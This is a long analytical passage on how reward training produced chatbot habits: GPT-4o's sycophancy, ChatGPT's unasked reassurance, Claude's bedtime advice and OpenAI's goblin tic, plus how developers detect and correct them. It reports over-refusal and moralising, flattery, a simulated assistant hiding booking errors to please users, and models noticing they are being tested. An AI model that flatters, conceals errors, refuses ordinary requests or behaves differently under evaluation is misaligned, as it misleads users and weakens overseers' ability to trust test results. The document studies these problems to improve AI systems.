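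OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Franzen asks why a company would have expert testers if it gives their expertise no more weight than the enthusiasm of ordinary users. The experts' unease was the only evidence against the update that did not depend on users' immediate approval. OpenAI should have investigated it before launch, even though it was vague and a company that delayed every release over a vague feeling would release very little.

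### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good, and to give its expert testers more say. It also promised an optional early-testing phase for users, clearer announcements of small updates, more control over ChatGPT's personality, and more weight on long-term satisfaction. When Georgetown Law reviewed the response in July 2025, OpenAI had not published technical details of its corrections or arranged independent verification.

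OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy has the clearest evidence behind it. A week after the Georgetown review, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave sycophancy scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 and reported that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This directly addresses the weakness in the April update by adding a reward that discourages flattery. But it could also recreate the problem with the A/B test if the same scorer, or a similar one, produced both the reward and the test results. The card does not say how similar the two scorers were.

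OpenAI also began to announce smaller changes. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces a notice that the company was making GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal. OpenAI said that users would see small touches such as "Good question", "not flattery", and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The poster complained that "Great question!" was now turning up in replies where it had not appeared before. The notice does not give the tests' definition of sycophancy, so it is unclear whether this would count.

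OpenAI did what it had promised on personality. By late 2025 users could choose styles such as "candid" or "friendly", and later versions let them adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The company also extended its published safety tests in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts.

The change that most directly addresses the stated cause is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI gives no details about it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August, OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It does not say that it has stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' preferences also still affect which model answers them. GPT-5's *router*, which chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length, is trained partly on how often users prefer a response.

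In the same August statement, OpenAI says that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they accomplish what they came for, but that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. HH had done well on daily returns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. A target for daily users can influence which version of a model the company releases, even though it is not a training reward.

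Outsiders know least about whether OpenAI would now block a release over sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card reports sycophancy scores but doesn't specify a score that would have stopped the launch. Internal records might answer the question. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By October, the company faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm the model had allegedly caused, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

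### Whether to train on thumbs at all

Some critics think the weighting was not the main mistake. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the longer statement but considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly the company's interim chief executive in 2023, wants no reward to come from users. He argues that a model can cheat on user approval by manipulating people, which he considers worse than getting undeserved marks on a mathematics test. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

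There is a reasonable case for keeping the data. Users ask about things that no test designer would think of, and they often know when an answer has failed them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues' model, trained on reactions from real users, developed much milder side effects than the April update's. User complaints were also part of the reason OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

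One compromise would be to train mainly on thumbs-down ratings, which would reward the model less for seeking praise. This fits Chai's experiments with star ratings, where avoiding poor replies helped more than pursuing the top rating. But people also press thumbs-down on unwelcome news. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the booking assistant learned to hide errors because users disliked hearing about them.

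A more cautious option is to use thumbs ratings only to find problems. Staff would read the conversations that users disliked, decide what went wrong in each, and write the correction themselves. Training would then not directly reward the model for pleasing the users who vote. This is slower and more expensive than training on the votes, and it would still miss the flattering replies that users enjoyed, because nobody would have reported them.

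## ChatGPT's unasked reassurance and Claude's bedtime advice

In early 2026, users of ChatGPT and Claude complained about care they had not asked for. ChatGPT told people to take a breath and assured them that they were not broken. Claude told them to go to sleep, sometimes in the morning. Both habits sound like therapy, and Claude's could also cut a conversation short. A reward based on users' moods could have produced the reassurance, as one did in RLVER, and a reward for shorter conversations could have produced the bedtime advice. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it used such a reward, and both habits have other plausible causes.

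### What OpenAI changed in GPT-5.3

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes Reddit complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model. Users wrote that they felt "infantilized" because it responded as if they were panicking when they only wanted information. It told them to "stop spiraling", and some cancelled their subscriptions.

OpenAI accepted the criticism. When it announced a new version on 3 March in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it wrote that the older model could come across as "cringe" and overbearing, and that it made "unwarranted assumptions" about users' intentions or emotions. The new model would use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

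The announcement compares how GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 answer someone who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 begins with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI calls this unnecessary and unhelpful, and praises GPT-5.3 for answering directly.

But GPT-5.3's answer contains at least as much reassurance. Its first sentence says that people who struggle with dating there don't usually have anything wrong with them. It later tells the user "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure". It also tells the user that they tend to want authenticity and depth, which the question doesn't mention. That could come from earlier conversations, since the reply also refers to a planned move to New York. OpenAI chose this example to show the improvement, but here the fix removed a stock opening and left most of the reassurance in place.

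OpenAI gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but gives no count of unasked reassurance in either model, so outsiders can't tell how much the reassurance declined. It says that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks.

### Training on replies to people in distress

The announcement doesn't explain where the reassurance came from. One possible source is training that OpenAI had described about four months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to recognise and support people in distress.

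OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how some psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote ideal replies and others rated the models' replies for safety. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations and trained the model to follow these guides. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of compliant replies rose from 27% to 92%.

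In one published reply, the model tells a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts to breathe in for four seconds and out for six. It says the feeling doesn't mean the user is "crazy", then adds, "You're not in trouble. You're not being judged." This may be a good way to talk to someone who is terrified. The unasked "Take a breath" and "you're not broken" similarly tell the user to calm down and deny something the user may never have feared. The training could have spread this manner to ordinary messages, much as CollabLLM's habit of asking clarifying questions spread from coding to reading comprehension.

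Such a spillover is hard to avoid because distress is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a model responds with comfort to 90% of those messages and mistakenly does the same with 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would respond with comfort to 45 that contain such signs and about 1,000 that don't. OpenAI makes this point about its system for finding sensitive conversations, but the same arithmetic applies to a model deciding whether someone needs comforting. The company's pre-launch tests in this area concentrate on difficult conversations, so they would show the model's successes without revealing how often it comforts people unnecessarily.

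The pressure probably continued after October. OpenAI wrote that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models, which would have included GPT-5.2.

### Whether a reward for pleasing users fits better

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update made clear that it trains on users' reactions, and a comforting opening could easily win a comparison between two replies. But users hated the phrases, which counts against this explanation, because a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should discourage what annoys people.

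That objection isn't decisive, because the people who complained may have been a minority, and a rating of one reply doesn't reflect that the user has already read "take a breath" nine times. Sword Health's counselling model learned to say "Okay" from preferences that had the same weakness.

The distress training still has more evidence behind it. OpenAI has documented it, it came before the complaints, and its sample replies resemble the phrases that users disliked. It would also help explain the needless refusals and moralising introductions that OpenAI corrected in GPT-5.3. When asked to help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, GPT-5.2 began with a long account of what it could not do. A model trained to look for danger might treat an archery question as a possible attack and a dating question as a possible crisis. A reward for pleasing users would explain the reassurance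 but not the refusals, since few people enjoy being refused.

All of this evidence is circumstantial, and several causes could have worked together. For example, OpenAI had been making GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal.

OpenAI could settle the question by training one version of the model without the distress examples and another without the rewards based on user feedback, then giving both the same few thousand everyday messages and counting the unasked reassurance. It has run a simpler check on a later safeguard, which gives ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that build up over time. OpenAI found that in everyday chats, replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. Counting specific phrases would be more sensitive, because a user may not mind seeing "take a breath" once.

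### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In May, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of Reddit users had described this behavior, some of them months earlier. Claude told one user to go to sleep "For the THIRD time tonight". Another wrote that it often recommended rest at about 8:30 in the morning and promised to continue the next day. Some users found the advice thoughtful and others found it irritating. Glitchwire, a small website, quotes a complaint from early April and describes a user who had just started work when Claude suggested that they had "done enough for today".

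Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, replied on X that this was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. In further remarks quoted in IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026), he said that Claude sometimes told him to sleep during the day, and that the advice was "very useful when right" but sometimes too "coddling". His posts confirm that the habit was real and that Anthropic considered it a fault, but they don't explain what caused it.

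Nobody outside Anthropic knows how common the bedtime advice was. People post when Claude tells them to go to bed in the morning, but not when it finishes a task without mentioning sleep. Suppose 300 people have complained. If one in ten affected users writes a post, Claude has given the advice to 3,000 people. If only one in 10,000 does, the number is three million.

A rise in complaints also cannot show that the habit was spreading, because Claude was gaining users and press coverage prompts people to share their own examples. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi complains that people reacting to a later Claude model "draw global conclusions from local data". A reliable estimate would need a random sample of conversations and would have to separate unprompted advice from replies to users who had mentioned being exhausted.

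### Explanations for the bedtime advice

IBM notes that some users blame Claude's bedtime advice on its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing and not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance" that isn't in their interest. A model trained on this guidance could apply it too broadly and treat any long session as excessive.

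Anthropic's page about protecting users' wellbeing says the company uses reinforcement learning to teach Claude appropriate replies on sensitive topics. It bases what counts as appropriate on people's preferences and its own ideas about Claude's character. As described, the reward depends on the content of replies, not on how or when a conversation ends.

Quiroz-Gutierrez considers a deliberate wellbeing feature unlikely because Claude has no information about how much someone uses it. This is a good objection to a planned feature, which would presumably rely on a clock or a usage record, but it is much weaker against a side effect of training, because a model can learn to repeat a caring phrase without access to either. Claude's mistakes about the time also fit a side effect better.

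Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that hidden instructions might be responsible. Outsiders can partly check this because Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its consumer apps. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes a new instruction in the prompt for Opus 4.7, which was released on 16 April. It tells Claude not to ask users who want to end the conversation to stay, or try to "elicit another turn". A model might overapply this and encourage people to leave, but the complaints began before the instruction appeared. The same prompt also told Claude to finish tasks rather than stop partway, and the complaints continued.

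Claude receives more than the published prompt. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a model released in July, mentions a reminder that Anthropic can attach to a user's message in a long conversation to help Claude keep to its instructions. It doesn't include the reminder's text. If the spring models received a similar reminder and it mentioned wellbeing, it could have led to the advice in the same long conversations where people noticed it.

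**Imitation.** Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may be repeating phrases from similar situations in its training text, which contains a lot about people's need for sleep. This would explain why the advice sounds natural, and perhaps why it comes at the wrong hour, since a long technical exchange may look like late-night work even if the user started at seven in the morning.

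Imitation alone is a less convincing explanation, because other chatbots were also trained on a great deal of text about sleep. One user quoted by Glitchwire claimed that the bedtime advice was "never a thing before 4.6", meaning the Claude models from February 2026. If that is true, something changed in how Anthropic trained or instructed the model around then. But one person's memory is poor evidence, and simply using Claude more could have made the advice more noticeable.

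**Long conversations.** A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Derikiants also suggested that Claude may produce closing phrases when this window is nearly full. A Reddit user quoted by IBM gave a similar explanation, that Claude realises it will soon make mistakes and is too polite to ask for a new chat.

Length could matter even if the model has no such awareness. Very long conversations between people tend to be near their end, so a model that imitates them may become more likely to say good night as the transcript grows. Neither version explains bedtime advice to someone who has just started chatting, unless that person was continuing an old conversation.

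**Saving computing power.** Shorter conversations cost Anthropic less, and RTTNews' *Anthropic Explains Claude's 'Go To Bed' Messages As Quirky AI Trait* (2026) notes that high demand had caused several outages that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez doubts this motive because Anthropic had just made a large deal for more capacity. But the deal was recent and the complaints went back months, so the deal doesn't rule the motive out. A stronger reason for doubt is that Anthropic can save money more directly by limiting how many messages people send. Users who stay to argue with the advice also use more computing power, and no evidence for this theory has emerged beyond the motive itself.

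Anthropic might have trained Claude with a penalty for each turn, or with simulated users who gave a higher reward when they left satisfied. In RLVER, for example, a successful conversation ended with a grateful goodbye. A model trained this way could learn to say goodbye first, but no one has reported that Anthropic used such a reward.

Claude's bedtime advice would not require a reward for ending conversations. The model that Han and colleagues trained on heart emojis began to say needless goodbyes even though its reward did not depend on how conversations ended. If the people or models that judged Claude's replies slightly preferred a caring closing line, training could have made such lines common in the same way.

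Claude's bedtime advice seems most likely to come from wellbeing or character training combined with imitation of how people end long sessions. This fits the advice's caring tone and its appearance at the wrong times of day, and Anthropic has confirmed that it trains for both wellbeing and character, but the explanation remains a guess. Developers have traced a verbal habit to a particular reward before, but Anthropic does not appear to have published an analysis of this habit.

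### Planned ways of stopping or interrupting a chat

Claude can also end some conversations by design. Anthropic first gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that matters morally. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed what the company calls apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

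Claude may close a chat only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a persistently abusive or harmful conversation. It should not close a chat when someone may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can't add messages to a closed chat but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

The bedtime advice has none of these features. It appears during ordinary work, it is only text, and the user can ignore it and keep typing.

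The rules for closing chats have changed since then. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model to end an abusive chat after one warning, while the September prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the ability. When he asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions. Chatbots can be wrong about their own instructions, but this answer is another reason not to conclude much from the absence of sleep advice in the published prompts.

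Break reminders are also separate from both habits. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025. In *Claude AI may ask you if you're using it too much*, Lovejoy (2026) reported in July that Claude may ask people about overuse, which sounds like a planned feature. Once such a feature exists, users will find it harder to tell a scheduled reminder from a habit of the model.

### Whether Anthropic fixed it

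The fix McAllister hoped for is difficult to confirm. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests that included user wellbeing. For Mythos 5.1, a more capable model from September, Anthropic reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests, which also cover wellbeing. These tests mainly check how a model handles risky or sensitive requests, so a model could pass them all and still tell users to go to bed at the wrong time of day.

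The Opus 5 prompt doesn't instruct Claude to avoid telling users to go to bed, although Anthropic does use prompts to suppress other verbal habits. The prompt for Opus 4.6 told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed that line for Opus 4.7, which Willison presumed no longer needed it, but restored it for Opus 5. There may be no similar line about sleep because training solved the problem, or because Anthropic didn't consider it serious enough to mention.

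### Experiments that could identify the cause

Outsiders could test some of the explanations, because Anthropic lets developers use Claude with their own system prompts. They could take saved conversations, change one thing at a time, generate the next reply many times, and count how many replies include unprompted advice to rest.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
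|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | Include it or leave it out | The advice is rarer without the prompt |
| Long conversations | Shorten the conversation but keep the topic and stated time | The advice is rarer in short versions |
| Imitation of human text | Compare the model before and after its later training | The habit is already common before later training |
| Wellbeing or character training | Leave those examples and rewards out of a training run | The habit does not develop, or is much weaker |
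| Reward on endings | Leave that reward out of a training run | The habit does not develop, or is much weaker |

Changing the stated time would also help. If Claude recommends sleep as often at 8:30 in the morning as at midnight, it is responding to something other than the time.

Only Anthropic can run the last three comparisons. Before testing whether a reward on endings explains the behavior, it could say whether any reward used to train these models depended on a conversation's length or on how it ended. If none did, that explanation would be ruled out without any training runs.

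## How developers look for these habits and correct them

OpenAI's models kept comparing things to goblins, and the company used its own training records to trace the habit to a reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the search. The reward scored the style of a reply rather than a conversation outcome, but developers could use the same steps to find the source of flattery or needless questions. Nobody has publicly traced Claude's bedtime advice to a reward.

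### Tracing the goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the first link to a cause only months later, after GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

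The first clue was that most of the goblins appeared in replies from one personality, Nerdy. ChatGPT users could choose this personality, whose system prompt asked the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common per reply with this personality as without it. If the cause had been a general fashion for the word on the internet, goblins would have been spread more evenly. But the system prompt alone could have produced this pattern, even without a reward.

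OpenAI checked the rewards by comparing replies the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with those words higher.

Comparing replies to the same task removes differences between tasks, but the replies can still differ in other ways. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general rather than goblins specifically. OpenAI could test this by changing "little goblin" to "little nuisance" in the same reply and scoring it again. Either preference would make goblin mentions spread, but the remedies would differ. If the reward favours playfulness, a model that stops mentioning goblins may pick up another playful tic. OpenAI did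 find other such tics, including mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in replies without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often replies mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate rose from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from replies with the prompt to replies without it.

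References to goblins could also spread through reused text. Developers often train models to imitate replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Retraining without the suspect reward

OpenAI's account does not include a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. Some other part of training might have encouraged whimsy everywhere, which would also make the two rates rise together. The matched replies make this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out among the signals OpenAI checked, but they can't show how many of the goblin mentions the reward caused.

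One such run might not be enough, because training also depends on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times, asking it after each answer to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Every 50 steps, Zhong saved a copy of the model and tested it on 62 prompts that were not used in training. Some models began to claim human-like feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another said that its own answers deserved full marks.

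Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward probably varies far more between runs than one with a fixed reward. But even moderate variation can mislead developers. Suppose a habit develops in half of all runs regardless of the reward. A developer who trains once with the suspect reward and once without it has a one-in-four chance of seeing the habit only in the first run, and would then wrongly blame the reward. With three such pairs of runs, the chance of seeing that result in all three is one in 64.

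### Habits that random samples miss

Developers can automatically search every reply for a word like "goblin". But flattery and emotional pressure take many forms, so a person or an LLM judge has to read the conversations to find them, and a person can read only a sample.

Suppose a chatbot has learned to encourage bad decisions in 2% of its users, the smallest susceptible group in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and does so in 80% of their chats. If everyone chats equally often, the habit appears in 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6% of conversations. The chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations contain no example is

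(1 − 0.016)^100 = 0.20

so reviewers would miss the habit entirely about one time in five. They would need 186 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One example could also look like an isolated mistake, and the chance of finding three or more among 100 conversations is only about 22%.

Reading several chats from each person would make the pattern easier to recognise, because nearly all of a susceptible user's chats would show it. But reviewers would also be more likely to miss the pattern entirely. If they read five chats from each of 20 users, they would miss it about two-thirds of the time because the sample would include no susceptible users.

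Some of the users developers worry about are so rare that a small random sample will probably miss them. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, but a random sample of 100 would have an 86% chance of including none of them. Reviewers would need to sample about 2,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

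An overall average can understate how common a habit is in some kinds of conversation, so it is better to divide the conversations into groups and examine each separately. Anthropic did this by topic for conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships.

Comparing a chatbot's replies across groups of users works only if developers choose the right groups. Few developers would think to sort users by favourite colour, the only cue that distinguished users in one version of Williams and colleagues' experiment. Grouping users by how they rate replies might be more useful, because a habit learned from ratings should be most common in replies to the people who rate it highly.

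OpenAI combines measurements of live traffic with prepared tests. In the GPT-5.1 system card, a safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI explains that live measurements can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing. The prepared tests are closer to a worst case. The new model typically has to continue a very long conversation in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. This makes rare failures easier to find, but the failure rate in these tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

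### Tests over several turns

A weakness of prepared conversations is that the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model and tries to get it to break OpenAI's policies. The tests cover mental health, self-harm and *emotional reliance* (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). OpenAI checks every model reply in these tests, but only the last one in its standard tests.

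The table gives the percentage of replies that complied with the policies. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and all four models are the Instant versions.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 81.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| Self-harm | 84.2 | 97.6 | 92.4 | 91.3 |

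The share of replies that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7% between the last two models. OpenAI reports that this change was not statistically significant, and that it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with live users. The scores vary a good deal. Two months earlier, OpenAI had scored GPT-5.2 at 95.2 for emotional reliance, four points below the figure in this table. OpenAI warns that comparison scores come from the latest version of each older model and may vary.

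Even a low violation rate per reply can add up over a conversation. If each reply had a 3.7% chance of breaking the policy, independently of the others, 31% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one violation, compared with 5% at the earlier rate. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real share would be lower, and OpenAI could report that share directly.

These tests don't measure whether a reply helped. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of a related model's card, thezvi objects that OpenAI counts only policy violations. A cold reply can comply with the policy, and so can one that tells a calm person to take a breath. The two cards also have no separate score for attempts to keep a user talking, although some of these attempts may count as encouraging emotional reliance. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps would be easy to adapt for this purpose, since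 it needed only a short conversation followed by a goodbye.

Length can distort test scores as well as rewards. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, awards points for each useful thing a reply contains, so longer replies have more chances to earn them. OpenAI began adjusting for this in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. On the main version of the test, a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.8 with replies averaging 2,208 characters, and GPT-5.3 scored 47.9 with replies averaging 1,724. After the adjustment, both score 49.6.

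Anthropic found a difference of this kind by looking at more than the scores. Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, but in some conversations about reducing the harm from risky behaviour, its replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

Independent researchers can test chatbots too, but their results depend on how they connect to the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Some used the ordinary chat page, and others used the API, the connection through which software sends messages to a model. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation. The results differed greatly between the two, so a test that uses only the API may not show what ordinary users get. This is a serious problem for outside testing because automated tests nearly always use the API.

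On the chat page, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and did less to reinforce delusions. Two conversations in the study could have almost the same average score but develop very differently from turn to turn. A model that starts by agreeing and later pushes back could have the same average as one that gets steadily more agreeable, though the second is probably worse for someone losing touch with reality. Because the study covered so few conversations, it is better evidence that these differences exist than of how large they are.

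A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cases in which a model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and lists awareness of being in a test as a limitation of its alignment results. The same awareness could make tests with simulated lonely users a poor guide to how the model treats real ones.

### Written rules about engagement

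OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against holding users' attention for its own sake. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. According to the Astra card, OpenAI's models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and should not present themselves to under-18s as a substitute for real-world relationships. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance.

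Developers sometimes ask for behaviour that might otherwise look like an unintended strategy. OpenAI's August statement says that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the arguments instead of giving an answer. If ChatGPT began asking more questions about personal decisions after that, OpenAI may have intended the change.

Outsiders can't tell from a written rule what the rewards favour. OpenAI says it considers agreement with its Model Spec when choosing rewards, but also considers whether users like the replies, so another reward with more weight can outweigh the rule. Tencent's game companion was instructed not to use meaningless retention tactics, but its reward rose whenever the simulated player became more likely to continue. Return visits, which OpenAI uses as a sign of usefulness, are similarly ambiguous because someone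 who has become dependent on ChatGPT also comes back every day.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI conceded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests. It has since published some results, including that Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in difficult conversations with users under 18. Such results are evidence about the model's behaviour, which matters most to users, but they don't show that the rewards are consistent with the rule. One part of training may be suppressing a habit that another part encourages, as OpenAI believes was happening with sycophancy before April 2025.

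Developers could check the rewards by scoring matched replies, as OpenAI did for the goblins. They could take 500 messages in which a user says goodbye and write two replies to each, one that lets the user go and one that raises a new topic. They could then report how often each reward gives the second reply the higher score. An outside auditor could publish those percentages without revealing how the rewards work. Neither company appears to have released such figures.

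### Where to make the correction

Once developers know about a habit, they can change the reward, the training data, the system prompt or the settings that users control.

| Change | What it can repair | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The incentive to learn the habit | Habits already in the model or in reused data |
| Training data | Bad examples, or a lack of good ones | Any reward that still favours the habit |
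| System prompt | A recognisable habit, within hours | The trained tendency, which can return without the prompt |
| User settings | Differences in taste | Habits that users enjoy or cannot see |

OpenAI needed several of these fixes for its models' habit of mentioning goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins at once, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant.

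The instruction hid the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the line and "let the creatures run free". OpenAI could treat this as a joke because the tic was harmless, but if the habit were flattery or emotional pressure, a company building its own product on the model, with its own system prompt, might bring the habit back without knowing it had ever existed.

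Filtering data is harder when the same words are appropriate in some replies and not in others. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so deleting every reply with a frog would have removed good examples. "Take a breath" is even harder to filter because it may help someone who is panicking. A filter for therapy-style talk would have to account for what the user needed. Williams and colleagues tried filtering with an LLM judge, and their results show how a model can learn whatever the judge lets through.

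Developers can also add examples of good behavior to the training data. Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude was most often sycophantic about relationships, and used them to create artificial training conversations for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too, which suggests that it learned more than a few scripted answers. But without a comparison run that left these conversations out, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

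Changing the reward addresses the cause most directly, but it requires more training and can create new incentives. Sword Health's penalties reduced this delay because they were applied while the model was still learning, but they worked only on faults that another model had detected.

User settings are useful when people want different things. Letting ChatGPT users adjust its warmth and enthusiasm is better than imposing one manner on everyone. But settings don't help a user who has received a false booking confirmation, and someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to turn it down. A setting was also the source of the goblin habit, which began in a style OpenAI trained for users who chose it and spread to users who had not.

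### Correcting too far

Correcting these habits can make a chatbot cold or abrupt. After OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic, users complained that it was too formal, and the company made it warmer. Claude's advice to users to go to bed may be another example.

OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-5.3 Instant, the release that toned down ChatGPT's unrequested reassurance, did worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm, both in the standard tests and in those with a simulated user. In the simulated-user tests, the drop was 0.9 points in the March figures and 5.2 points in new figures OpenAI published in May. On HealthBench, the model was 4.4 points better at asking for important missing information but 10.1 points worse at handling emergencies. Much of the problem with emergencies concerned when to ask for more information before telling someone to get urgent help.

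The release also changed how the model refused requests and used the web, so the new tone may not have caused these results. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tested the model on live users. Asking questions before answering can help in most health conversations but waste time in an emergency, so a test that counts only needless questions, or only missing ones, would be misleading.

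This kind of harm is easy to overlook because distress is rare. In the earlier example of a model that comforts too readily, about 1,000 of every 100,000 messages got needless comfort, while five of the 50 that showed signs of suicidal thoughts got none. Suppose that after a correction, the model comforts 40 of those 50 and about 200 of the rest. Its mistakes fall from about 1,005 to 210, and complaints would probably fall too, but it now fails to comfort ten of the 50 instead of five.

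Developers therefore need to report the two kinds of mistake separately. OpenAI does this for refusals in the Astra card by comparing how safely models handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones. It found that Astra improved on both and was less likely to add needlessly judgmental caveats. A similar comparison for comfort would use pairs of messages on the same subject, such as a plain question about dating in San Francisco and one from someone who has just had a painful breakup.

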